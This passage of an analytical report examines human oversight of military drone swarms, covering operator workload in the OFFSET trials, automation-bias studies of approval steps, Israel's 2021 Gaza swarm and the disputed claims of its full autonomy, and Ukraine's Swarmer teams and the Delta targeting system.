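The number of robots was a poor guide to overload in these trials. The highest share of overload estimates came with 26 simulated vehicles, and the one commander who wore the sensors with the largest swarm had none. While visitors were watching on the 16th, 16.2 per cent of the second commander's estimates were in overload, because the aim was to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. Both commanders complained most about picking out individual vehicles and having to talk to colleagues at the same time. This fits older laboratory findings collected in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), which suggest that workload can stay level as a swarm grows if the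 person directs the group rather than its members. With only two commanders and different conditions every day, the table doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed.

The 3.1 per cent figure is also an unreliable measure of how often a person commanding 100 robots is overloaded. Some of the estimates come from periods when the commander was waiting for the network to restart, and some from shifts with about 30 robots. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. The score therefore couldn't rise when the commander had too much to look at, which is the kind of overload one would most expect in this job. The score may also overstate workload, since stress seems to have raised its physical component.

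On that shift, at least, the "100" was a running total, not a hundred physical robots moving at once. During the visitors' 35 minutes, 74 different physical robots went out, many of them more than once, and the count reached 103 different vehicles after simulated ones joined. According to C4ISRNET, Raytheon put 130 physical and 30 simulated drones under a single operator in the final experiment. Both figures fall short of the 200-plus that each company had intended to put under one operator, according to the defence publisher Janes.

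Newer work suggests that a change in the number of drones can matter as much as the number itself. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. After a small drop in swarm size, participants generally found the smaller swarm as demanding as, or more demanding than, a swarm that had stayed at that size since the previous clip. They identified the missing drone less accurately when eight or more drones had been added at once than when the size had stayed the same. The samples were small and the task was artificial, since software could easily report a missing drone. Still, the size of a real swarm changes abruptly when drones crash or return from a battery change, and a test with a fixed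 number of drones would miss the effect of these changes on the operator.

### What the coded tags left out

The printed codes made the OFFSET missions possible, but they also removed the hardest part of target recognition, because the robots did not have to judge by appearance whether a person was a fighter or a civilian, or whether an object was a weapon or something harmless like a grain auger. The display described in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) listed each tag's number, its position, the robot that had read it and what it stood for, such as a medic, a civilian or a building. If the camera read the code correctly, the system looked up the tag's identity in a table and triggered the robot's assigned response.

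So the commander rarely had to question whether a find was labeled correctly. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software might add to the commander's workload by producing false identifications or requiring the display to show confidence levels, but they don't say by how much. OFFSET tested only the task of directing the swarm, while an officer in the farmland search would also have to work through its 118 marks.

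A comfortable workload also does not show that someone is deciding well, because people who accept every suggestion without checking have less work to do. A chest strap would probably record a careless reviewer as less burdened than a careful one, so automation bias could look like success. Measuring the quality of decisions requires a task with known right answers, some of which conflict with the machine's advice.

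### Friend or foe in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, the person then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

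People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20 per cent among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. But these figures count every change of answer, including those where good advice rightly led someone to drop a wrong answer. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

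Results from the general public may not apply to soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, and this time they separated switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed it and switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 per cent of the time.

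Those percentages understate how often people made the mistake, because the AI's advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

They also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. This result looks less reliable. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about the number expected if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, many of the "rejections" may be rounds where the cadet was already right and had nothing to change. The figure is therefore weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice as much as the public does.

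It is uncertain why the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI as the reason, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the test three years later. The gap in resisting wrong advice remained after adjustment for practice scores and AI background. However, AI background had no clear effect of its own in that analysis, which fits poorly with both the curve in the earlier study and the idea that lessons about AI protect the cadets.

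The test was probably easier than reviewing a swarm's nominations, for two reasons. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer with a nomination queue typically sees the word "howitzer" along with the picture. The test also covered only the error of acting on bad advice. It couldn't measure failures to notice something because the system raised no alert, which is how an officer would overlook guns that the recognition software missed.

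### How much an approval step can catch

If an officer reviewed the one-look list from the farmland, with its 18 real guns and 100 false alarms, and approved false alarms at the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, about eight would get through. Even if the officer also approved all 18 real guns, nearly a third of the approved targets would be false alarms. At the public's rate, about half would be. The approval step would help a lot in both cases, since without it 85 per cent of the attacks would be on false alarms, but the remaining list would still be far from safe to attack.

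(The illustration borrows rates from aircraft pictures, so it shouldn't be mistaken for a forecast. The rates also leave out people who were wrong from the start and whom the advice merely confirmed. On the other hand, a real targeting process has further checks.)

Better software doesn't necessarily fix this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The same could happen with the cleanest farmland list, where 94 per cent of the marks were right. The reviewer would see fewer errors but might catch a smaller share of them, so the number missed could rise or fall.

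In real operations, human supervisors have both trusted automated systems too much and wrongly overridden them. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, and say that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the shootdown, because the crew made the decision to fire.

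Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* takes the argument further. It calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology or in greater autonomy, and locates the danger in people's over-reliance on it. This is only partly convincing, because over-reliance does harm when the machine is wrong. The harm depends on the false alarm rate multiplied by the reviewer's tendency to accept false alarms, so reducing either one helps. The approval step therefore shouldn't be treated as proof of control, but that is a weak reason to worry less about the software.

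### Training, displays and fewer alerts

Defenders of human approval can reply that these are problems of preparation and design. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on cases from cars, airliners and air defence, and recommends training, design and better processes as remedies. The evidence is stronger for some of these remedies than for others.

The West Point result is encouraging for training, though it only compares groups. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The public made almost no distinction. Officers who weigh a system's test record can use the system more sensibly, provided that the record is accurate and applies to the terrain they face. If a supplier's label overstates the testing,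 the same habit will lead them to trust the system too much. A stronger test of training would assign officers at random to a course and then give them wrong advice to catch.

Display design has somewhat better support. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. For a swarm, this suggests showing the officer the picture and asking for an identification before revealing the software's label. This takes time, perhaps most of the 20 seconds allowed for each mark in the farmland search, but it gives the officer an independent judgement to compare with the label.

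The OFFSET headset instead filtered its display. By default, the commander saw only the finds that the software ranked as most relevant, but could call up the rest. Adams and colleagues believe this helped make the workload manageable. They may well be right, but they didn't run any missions without the filter for comparison.

The case for limiting alerts rests on general research on workload. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) reviews findings that frequent interruptions add to a person's workload and that performance declines when the workload exceeds what the person can handle. It also reports that too little work harms performance, which is consistent with Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's warning about complacency. A sensible limit would therefore match the flow of nominations to the number of reviewers and the time each check takes, and hold any excess nominations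 until a reviewer is free.

A limit also requires a rule for which marks to hold back. If the software passes on only the 30 marks with the highest confidence, the reviewer gets more time for each, but the auger stays on the list and the software may drop a well-camouflaged real gun before anyone sees the picture.

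## Israel's use of drone swarms over Gaza in 2021

In May 2021, Israeli paratroopers sent groups of quadcopters over Gaza to look for rocket launch sites, which other forces then attacked. Most accounts call this the first use of a drone swarm in combat. In The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021), the Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar doubted that anyone could be sure it was the first, but called it one of the first times that Israel had officially acknowledged such an attack.

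The fighting lasted 11 days. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad fired more than 4,000 rockets and mortar shells at Israel, and hid launchers underground in gardens and schoolyards. One Israeli drone photograph shows 14 buried launchpads in the yard of one school. According to the military news site StrategyPage (2021), Israel couldn't find all such sites in the 2014 war without sending in ground troops, which took time and led to more Israeli casualties. The army then began developing ways to find them from the air.

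### Where the account comes from

Most of the public detail comes from three Israeli outlets. The earliest report is Eshel's *IDF Debuts Drone Swarms to Seek and Attack Hidden Targets* (2021), which the defence news site Defense Update published on 13 June. It describes how the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) converted a mortar support company in the paratroopers' brigade into a "seek-and-destroy" company with drones from the arms maker Elbit Systems. The news site Walla later interviewed the company's commander, whom the press could identify only as Major "Mem". On 10 July, The Times of Israel quoted that interview and added its own reporting.

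The commander told Walla that the company had flown more than 30 sorties with the swarms, which "collected precise intelligence and assisted other drones to carry out attacks". The military kept the operation secret during the fighting, then allowed the press to publish part of the story. The public record is therefore what the military chose to release, mostly an officer's account of their own unit's success. This is no reason to doubt that the sorties took place, but the record probably leaves out any mistakes.

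The accounts differ on what the drones were looking for. According to The Times of Israel, each quadcopter watched its own area of southern Gaza, and when the army detected a rocket or mortar launch, armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source. Defense Update describes a more ambitious search, in which the drones' pictures went into a command system called Torch 750. The system compared them with intercepted communications and other intelligence, and had tools for spotting anomalies that might reveal a hidden enemy.

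These two kinds of search carry different risks of error. A rocket leaving the ground is hard to mistake for anything else, so a swarm that waits for launches should produce few false alarms of the grain-auger kind. But a launch doesn't show who is in the house next door, and the crew may have gone by the time a shell arrives. A search for anomalies has the same problem as the farmland search, because a crowded city is full of unusual but harmless things. The company may well have done both, but nobody has published how many of its targets came from each.

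It is also uncertain how much the drones coordinated with one another. The Times of Israel writes that they all communicated, but drones that each watch a fixed patch could work without changing course in response to one another's findings. Inbar sets a fairly low standard for a swarm, counting a light show over Jerusalem as one. RealClearDefense's *Swarm Talk* calls the Gaza group a true swarm that made collective decisions, but concedes that little is known about the event.

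### The claim of full autonomy

On 30 June, New Scientist magazine reported on the swarm, and over the following days other outlets published conflicting versions of its story. ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world’s first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat* says a human issued commands to drones that AI had linked into one network. The Sun, a British tabloid, said in a headline that the drones hunted Hamas "with NO human input", and War News Updates' *In A World First Israel Used AI-Guided Swarm Of Combat Drones* (2021) reproduced that headline. Both accounts credit New Scientist. Fox News wrote that the army had used AI "to identify and strike targets", which does not specify whether a person approved the strikes.

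An entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, goes further. *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* calls the swarms "fully autonomous" and says that after launch they identified and attacked targets without human intervention, killing numerous militants. AI wrote this summary, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view. Anyone who finds the entry in a list of AI incidents could still easily mistake it for established fact.

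| Question | First reports | Later retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Did the drones search in groups? | Yes, in both Defense Update and The Times of Israel | Yes |
| Who carried out the attacks? | The Times of Israel: other armed aircraft and ground units. Its quotation from the commander: "other drones". Defense Update: the company, with drones among its means of attack | OECD: the swarm itself |
| Did a person assess targets first? | Defense Update: the company assessed them at its command post. The Times of Israel doesn't say | ForkLog: a human directed the swarm. The Sun and OECD: no human role |

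The first reports support the claim that groups of drones searched with some autonomy and that their findings led to attacks, but not the claim that the drones chose whom to attack. Defense Update comes closest to supporting the second claim, because it calls the drones "autonomous", says the company's equipment could deliver precision attacks, and credits "drone swarms" with the whole sequence from search to strike. But the same passage says that the company assessed the targets at its command post and then struck those "selected for engagement". An "autonomous" drone can plan its own route while a person selects the targets.

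Two other stories of the time may have added to the confusion, since a hurried reader could conclude from them that the swarm found and killed people by itself. IFLScience's *First "AI War"* introduced the Gaza swarm right after discussing a UN report about Libya, where a drone had possibly attacked people "without human input". Israeli Military Intelligence also spoke of the "first AI war", but it was referring to software that helped human analysts search satellite and aerial images for launchpads.

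Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, rejected that reading within weeks. In Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), Kallenborn found no indication that the swarm had decided on its own whom to kill, described it as small and under human control, and added that a treaty banning autonomous weapons would probably not cover it. The same is probably true of the unarmed quadcopters over the farmland.

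A later claim about the software, if true, would also suggest that people directed the drones. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2022) says the software was Legion-X, an Elbit system in which an operator defines which sensors will watch an area. In a demonstration of Legion-X reported by Janes (2022), the operator chose from a list of mission types and the machines carried out the mission themselves. This resembles the "box" that planners learned to give the Perdix drones. However, only StrategyPage connects Legion-X with Gaza, and in 2021 it wrote that Israel gave few details of either the quadcopters or the software.

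None of this shows that the human check was good. The evidence does not support the claim that the swarms were fully autonomous, though it does not rule it out, and the claim that a person carefully examined every target is no better supported.

### A decision that moved down the ranks

Defense Update gives the most useful evidence on what people decided, reporting that requests for fire previously went up through several levels of command and that approval could take hours. The new concept authorized company commanders to order and approve attacks with their own weapons or with supporting artillery, ships or aircraft. Going from finding a target to checking the damage reportedly took minutes.

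On this account, the army gave the decision to lower-ranking officers and sped it up. This helps because a launch crew may leave within minutes and the officers closest to the search have the most recent images. The company could also draw on intelligence previously held at much higher ranks. But each level that handles a request is another chance to notice a mistake, and the army removed some of those chances while the number of possible targets grew. Whether the change made civilians safer depends on what the company's staff saw before each attack and how long they looked at it, neither of which is public.

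### Did the swarm fly on 6 May?

Defense Update dates the company's first combat use to 6 May 2021, "as the fighting in the south erupted", which is almost certainly too early. An 11 May statement from the children's rights group DCI-Palestine, preserved by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, dates the escalation to the afternoon of 10 May. Gross (2021) wrote in The Times of Israel on Friday 14 May that fighting had broken out "earlier this week", but 6 May was the Thursday of the previous week.

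Defense Update also calls the war a "15-day conflict", so the 6 May date doesn't look like a misprint. Fifteen days from 6 May and 11 days from 10 May both end on 20 May, so Eshel seems to have dated the start of the war four days too early, perhaps by including the unrest that preceded it. The swarm probably first flew in combat on or after 10 May, but the exact date isn't public. The error is small, but it appears in the only early report that describes an assessment at the command post, so that description would be worth confirming from a second source.

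### What the army has not published

The army hasn't said who confirmed each target. "Assessed at the command post" could mean that an officer compared live video with a map of nearby homes, or that someone glanced at a marker on a tablet. It is also unclear whether a legal adviser took part or how often the staff rejected a target, so outsiders cannot judge from these accounts whether the company met its legal duty to verify targets.

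There is no figure for mistakes either. Defense Update reports that the company destroyed dozens of targets in more than 30 missions, but this counts only successes. Calculating a false alarm rate would require knowing how many sites the swarm reported, how many the staff rejected, and how many of the attacked sites had been misidentified. The company might have checked 50 reports or 500, and staff could have examined 50 much more closely.

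The harm from these attacks is also unknown. The Sun reported that 256 people were killed in Gaza and 13 in Israel over the whole conflict, but none of the first reports says how many died in strikes that the swarm helped to guide, or whether any of them were civilians. No published count therefore supports the OECD entry's reference to "numerous militant deaths".

The army evidently drew some conclusions from the operation, because its ground forces command recommended converting all the regular army's combat support companies in the same way over the following year. Any written review behind that recommendation doesn't appear to be public. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone swarms are coming to the Middle East* notes that Gaza was an easy setting, a small area where Israel controlled the airspace and apparently met little electronic interference. The operation therefore provides little evidence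 of what happens to human control when the radio link fails.

### Small drones in the wars since October 2023

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, small drones spread through Israel's ground forces much faster than before. The clearest link to the 2021 swarm is the army's experimental Ghost unit, which had developed the concepts that the paratroopers used over Gaza. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the unit uses packs of reconnaissance and attack drones to go from identification through "targeting, authorization, and elimination" without help from other units, and this approach spread quickly to the rest of the army during the Gaza war. The article lists authorisation as a separate step but doesn't specify who gives it or on what evidence.

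Most other reports describe people flying individual drones. In July 2024, the IDF's *Drone Footage of Armed Terrorists Inside a Civilian Residence In Shejaiya* reported that paratroopers identified fighters with a drone and killed them with tank and close-range fire. Before the army's assault on Gaza City, JNS's *IDF to deploy armed ‘bat’ drones during Gaza City op* reported a plan to give each company one reconnaissance drone. In 2026, instructors at an army drone school told Ynet that the ground forces had tens of thousands of drones, and that field units used them to identify enemies and designate targets. Soldiers at the school must master basic reconnaissance drones before they may fly armed ones. These reports describe the use of drones for targeting on a very large scale, but they aren't evidence of swarms.

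Much targeting now appears to start with these teams. In Ynet's *Israel's elite drone unit emerges as lethal force*, the commander of the Sky Rider unit says that its soldiers killed more than 700 Hamas and Hezbollah fighters or guided the strikes that did. The article also credits the unit with nearly 60 per cent of targeted strikes during long operations in Jabaliya, in northern Gaza. As in 2021, the count of fighters killed comes from the unit's own commander, with no figure for mistaken identifications.

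The Modern War Institute article argues that small drones are among the most effective tools for limiting civilian casualties, because soldiers can see more before they fire. This is plausible, but the article offers no casualty data, and some witnesses describe the opposite. In NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024), Adeeb Shaqfa says that an armed quadcopter killed his son Saher on a quiet afternoon in Rafah, then shot people who tried to help. The military told NPR that it was unaware of the incident, that the incident did not fit its directives, and that any suggestion that it intends to harm civilians was unfounded. Nothing in Shaqfa's account suggests a swarm. An investigator would need the drone's video and a record of who authorised the shots to find out whether the operator misidentified the people below.

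## Ukraine's small drone teams and the software that connects them

Ukrainian units have used small groups of coordinating drones, usually three at a time, in combat since 2024. The software comes from Swarmer, a company with Ukrainian roots that is listed on the US Nasdaq exchange. Much of the public detail comes from an unnamed Ukrainian officer and Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, who spoke to The Wall Street Journal for a 2025 report that To Vima republished in full as *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. These teams are a small part of the drone war. Far more attacks begin with a sighting shared in Delta, the armed forces' battlefield software, which connects thousands of ordinary drone crews.

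### A scout and two bombers

In a common Swarmer mission, one reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a Russian trench. The crew consists of a planner, an operator and a navigator. The operator assigns a search zone, and the reconnaissance drone looks for the enemy position and maps a route for the bombers. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the operator then orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can abort the mission. The drones decide when each bomber acts by comparing distance to the target, battery power and remaining bombs, which is enough coordination for the three aircraft to count as a swarm.

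It is less clear when the operator decides to attack. The officer told The Wall Street Journal that the operator gives the drones a zone and "the command to engage when it is spotted". The operator may see the trench on screen and then order the attack, which would mean that a person selects the target. Or the operator may give the order in advance, to take effect when the software finds a trench, in which case a person selects only the zone. *Drone Swarms Go to War* supports the first reading.

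Kupriienko has described something closer to the second. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) quotes an example in which ten drones are assigned to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment in a designated area. Kupriienko compares the area to a "kill box" in NATO doctrine, and says that whoever assigns the task remains responsible for making sure no civilians are inside. This establishes whom to blame, but it doesn't let that person see what the drones find or who enters the area after the launch.

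The three-person crew also replaces people who used to watch the pictures. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts three to six people for a single strike by a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. They include the pilot, someone watching sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. The officer using Swarmer's software said that a three-drone mission would need nine people without it. The three remaining roles don't include a commander. A commander may approve the mission beforehand or watch the video from elsewhere, but the published accounts don't mention it. If no commander does either, the operator who runs the mission is also the only person judging the target.

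The drones keep attacking until they recognise that the target has been destroyed, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*. This rule is workable for a truck but poor for a trench, because soldiers may surrender after the first bomb, before the trench is destroyed. Their lives then depend on the operator noticing and calling off the attack. But the operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, a restriction meant to give the enemy less opportunity to interfere. If those transmissions come at regular intervals, an order to abort is delayed by half a minute on average and by up to a minute, even when the link works perfectly.

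### Three drones or 690

Reports about Swarmer mix up what the software could manage, what the company has tested and what soldiers use.

| Drones in a group | What the number describes | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Usual combat mission, 2025 | The Ukrainian officer |
| Up to 8 | Largest combat group reported by 2025 | The same officer, about other units |
| 10 or more | FPV groups that the company was preparing for operational use, spring 2026 | Kupriienko |
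| Up to 25 | Largest test reported by 2025 | Kupriienko |
| More than 100 | Test in preparation, 2025 | Swarmer |
| 690 | Design limit | *Drone Swarms Go to War*; Kupriienko in 2026 |

In September 2025, Scroll.media asked Kupriienko how many drones the system could combine, and Kupriienko declined to answer without approval from Ukraine's General Staff (*Swarmer Raises $15 Million. We Spoke to the Company's Co-Founder About It*, 2025). By the following spring, Kupriienko was saying that one swarm could include up to 690 drones "today". That figure matches the earlier design limit, so it probably describes what the software permits, not a flight that anyone has made. In August 2026, *Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins*, by the Ukrainian analyst Veselov, still gave three, eight and 25 as the relevant swarm sizes and found that combat use remained tactical.

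Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, seems to contradict the company. He said in July 2026 that swarming software exists "but it is not combat proven yet" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). Part of the conflict is about definitions, because Pavlenko was talking about software that coordinates a strike without any operator involvement, and a Swarmer team has an operator. Part of it may be about scale. The British defence institute RUSI also concludes, in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine.

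Swarmer reports more than 100,000 combat missions, since April 2024 according to Kryzhanivska and since 2023 according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration filing summary* (2026). The officer's unit had flown a little over a hundred missions with the software. A total of 100,000 three-drone attacks would be hard to reconcile with what Pavlenko and RUSI observe, so the company's count may well include flights by single drones that carried its software.

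The newest official example is a simpler system that uses unarmed cargo drones. In November, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) described drones that take off one after another and find their way without satellite navigation. The operator marks an area, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the operator takes manual control of each drone in the final minutes. According to the ministry, one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. Kupriienko wouldn't call this swarming. He said on The Vertical Space podcast (*Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer*) that switching one operator between many drones doesn't count. This arrangement may be better for oversight, though, because a person gives each drone undivided attention when a mistake matters most.

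### Jamming, crews and the power to abort

Most drones in this war need a continuous radio link to a pilot. A jammer can overpower that link or the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position, causing the drone to crash or drift off course. Designers can strengthen the link or make the drone less dependent on it by letting software navigate, follow a target or choose one.

Jamming is a strong reason to make drones autonomous, but strengthening the link between pilot and drone is an alternative that keeps the decisions with a person. Ukrainian soldiers have often preferred it. Kupriienko told the podcast that software for steering a drone into its target had disappointed them, and that units found it more worthwhile to spend $200 on a better radio. Many also adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect. Crews had to fly these a little more slowly and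 carefully, but otherwise worked as before.

A cable doesn't reduce the number of pilots Ukraine needs, however. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) reports that Ukraine's leaders see drones as a possible solution to the army's manpower shortages. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, cites the same shortages as the reason for a plan by the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group to have one operator control five bombers. When one person controls five aircraft, software has to do most of the flying, even without jamming.

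Jamming is a reason to let a drone navigate by itself, and the shortage of crews is a reason to have one person supervise several drones. Neither requires the drone to choose its own target as long as it can send a person a picture before the attack. The case for letting the drone choose is much stronger when no picture gets through, but that is also when a person knows least about what the drone has found.

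A pilot can lose the ability to call off a strike after choosing the target. Some Ukrainian drones can lock on to an object and follow it with their own camera during the final approach. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the maximum lock-on distance at about two kilometres, which a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers in 80 seconds. The pilot can call off the attack during that time as long as the link to the drone holds. If the link fails, some drones continue the attack, and nobody can stop them if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted press report, describes models that chase and strike a target with no further human involvement.

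Designers could make a drone abort its attack whenever it loses contact, but the enemy could then stop every attack by jamming. A drone that continues after losing contact is more useful to the army using it, but nobody can call it off. Choosing between these designs is a decision about human control made before the flight, and it deserves as much scrutiny as the approval of the target.

Benjamin Obese-Jecty, a British member of parliament and former infantry officer, warned in a debate that a drone out of contact could switch to a different target on its own, according to Forces News' *AI-powered swarms that pick their own targets mark the future*. A milder version of this problem already occurs when tracking software locks onto the wrong feature. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, writes in the Modern War Institute's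 *Borrow What Works* that a skilled pilot can notice this error. Andreasen adds that experienced pilots often steer the last stretch by hand because they hit more often that way. For now, losing contact with the pilot can therefore reduce accuracy as well as remove the pilot's ability to call off the strike.

Kupriienko's remarks suggest that larger groups will be harder to stop. On the podcast, Kupriienko said that an operator with ten drones at the destination could still take over one and carry out the strike personally. According to Kryzhanivska's summary of a later interview, Kupriienko said that a person can intervene with a single drone but cannot with a swarm. The remarks are compatible if the second concerns groups too large or fast for anyone to follow. In that case, the abort button in today's three-drone teams is weak evidence that a person could control 100 drones.

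### How a sighting becomes a task

From 2014, a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka flew reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. Its findings reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. To reduce this delay, the group built Delta, a shared digital map that CSIS dates to 2016. Yaroslav Honchar, one of the group's founders, told Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, that NATO paid for the work while the Ukrainian army kept using paper maps for years. The Ministry of Defence took over the system in 2023, and the defence forces had officially adopted it by August 2024, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*.

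The map now combines drone video, commercial satellite images, radio intercepts, sound sensors, allied intelligence and reports that citizens send through a chatbot called eVorog. Méheut and Konovalova report one case in which the software combined scattered sightings that meant little individually and revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew. Some of these sources are weaker than others. A citizen's report may be hours old, and the sender may not be able to tell one gun from another.

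Andreasen gives the clearest account of what happens next. An operator has perhaps 30 live drone videos on screen, selected from a much larger pool in a part of Delta called Vezha. Recognition software called Avengers searches the connected videos in the background and flashes an alert beside one when it detects an object. A person looks at the object, labels it only as precisely as the evidence allows, for example "howitzer", "car" or "unknown", and publishes it to the map with the picture, position, time, source and their user name.

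A recorded sighting becomes a task when someone assigns it to a unit. *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) describes a module called Target Hub, in which units draw up target lists and assign strike missions on the map. The commander responsible for the area can often attack without asking a distant headquarters because higher commanders have already delegated the authority. Like the Israeli paratroopers in 2021, Ukraine has moved the decision to people closer to the fighting. Higher headquarters can still see the entry and redirect effort, but they no longer have to handle every request.

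An entry in Delta contains much more than the "howitzer, three sightings, high confidence" of the farmland search. The officer can open the picture, see when the crew took it and message the crew to ask whether the vehicle is still there. The entry's history also shows another unit's attempt to hit the same howitzer. This information helps only if the officer opens and reads the entry. Andreasen warns that an old position or a weak identification can send a drone that works perfectly to the wrong place.

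Méheut and Konovalova watched the process from an underground command post. On the video, green frames marked Russian equipment, blue frames marked Ukrainian forces, and orange frames marked objects that could be either. The display then marked a figure running along a tree line as a Russian soldier, using a red frame. A duty officer entered the figure's position, which appeared as a diamond on the map of every unit nearby, and within minutes three attack drones were on their way. The first missed, so the officer passed the location and a video of the attack to two more teams.

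The journalists don't describe a separate approval step, perhaps because standing orders already covered any Russian soldier in that area. They also don't say how the software, or a person, identified the figure as Russian. A running figure on a stretch of front that civilians have left is very likely to be a soldier, but that inference depends mostly on the location, so the same red frame over an inhabited village would deserve much less trust.

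The ministry wants AI to do more than draw frames. Danylo Tsvok, head of its AI centre, showed Méheut and Konovalova an assistant called SPECTR, which answers questions using Delta and other software. Commanders will soon be able to test it when planning attacks. If an officer asked such an assistant which target to strike first, the recommendation would depend on how the assistant had compared the targets, and the officer would need to know what it had left out.

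### Faster strikes, unknown errors

The best-known figure for Delta's speed comes from a battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps, who told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. This is one officer's estimate for artillery, although the news site NV presented it as a figure for drone strikes in *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*. It leaves out the time that software and people spent finding and labelling the target before the report.

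Whether losing that quarter of an hour made attacks less careful depends on how the time was used before. Andreasen describes American soldiers copying positions by hand from one computer system to another, and removing that work doesn't reduce scrutiny. If an intelligence officer spent some of the time checking the identification, losing it is more worrying. The Khartiia figure doesn't distinguish between these two uses of the time. Andreasen suggests a better measure for exercises, the time from detection to a *correct* decision, which would penalise units for making quick but wrong decisions.

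CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. *Drone Swarms Go to War* cites a New York Times figure that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties. These are different measures, since a mission can fail and a single shell can wound several people, but people often treat them as one statistic. Both cover drones of every kind, and neither measures how much of the damage comes from coordinated groups.

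According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, the monthly total of confirmed hits rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. The total includes Russian drones shot down as well as soldiers, vehicles, weapons and shelters. Over a year, DELTA collected 820,000 reports on the results of attacks. Almost 240,000 of these, or about three in ten, were about attacks on people, the kind of target that software is worst at judging.

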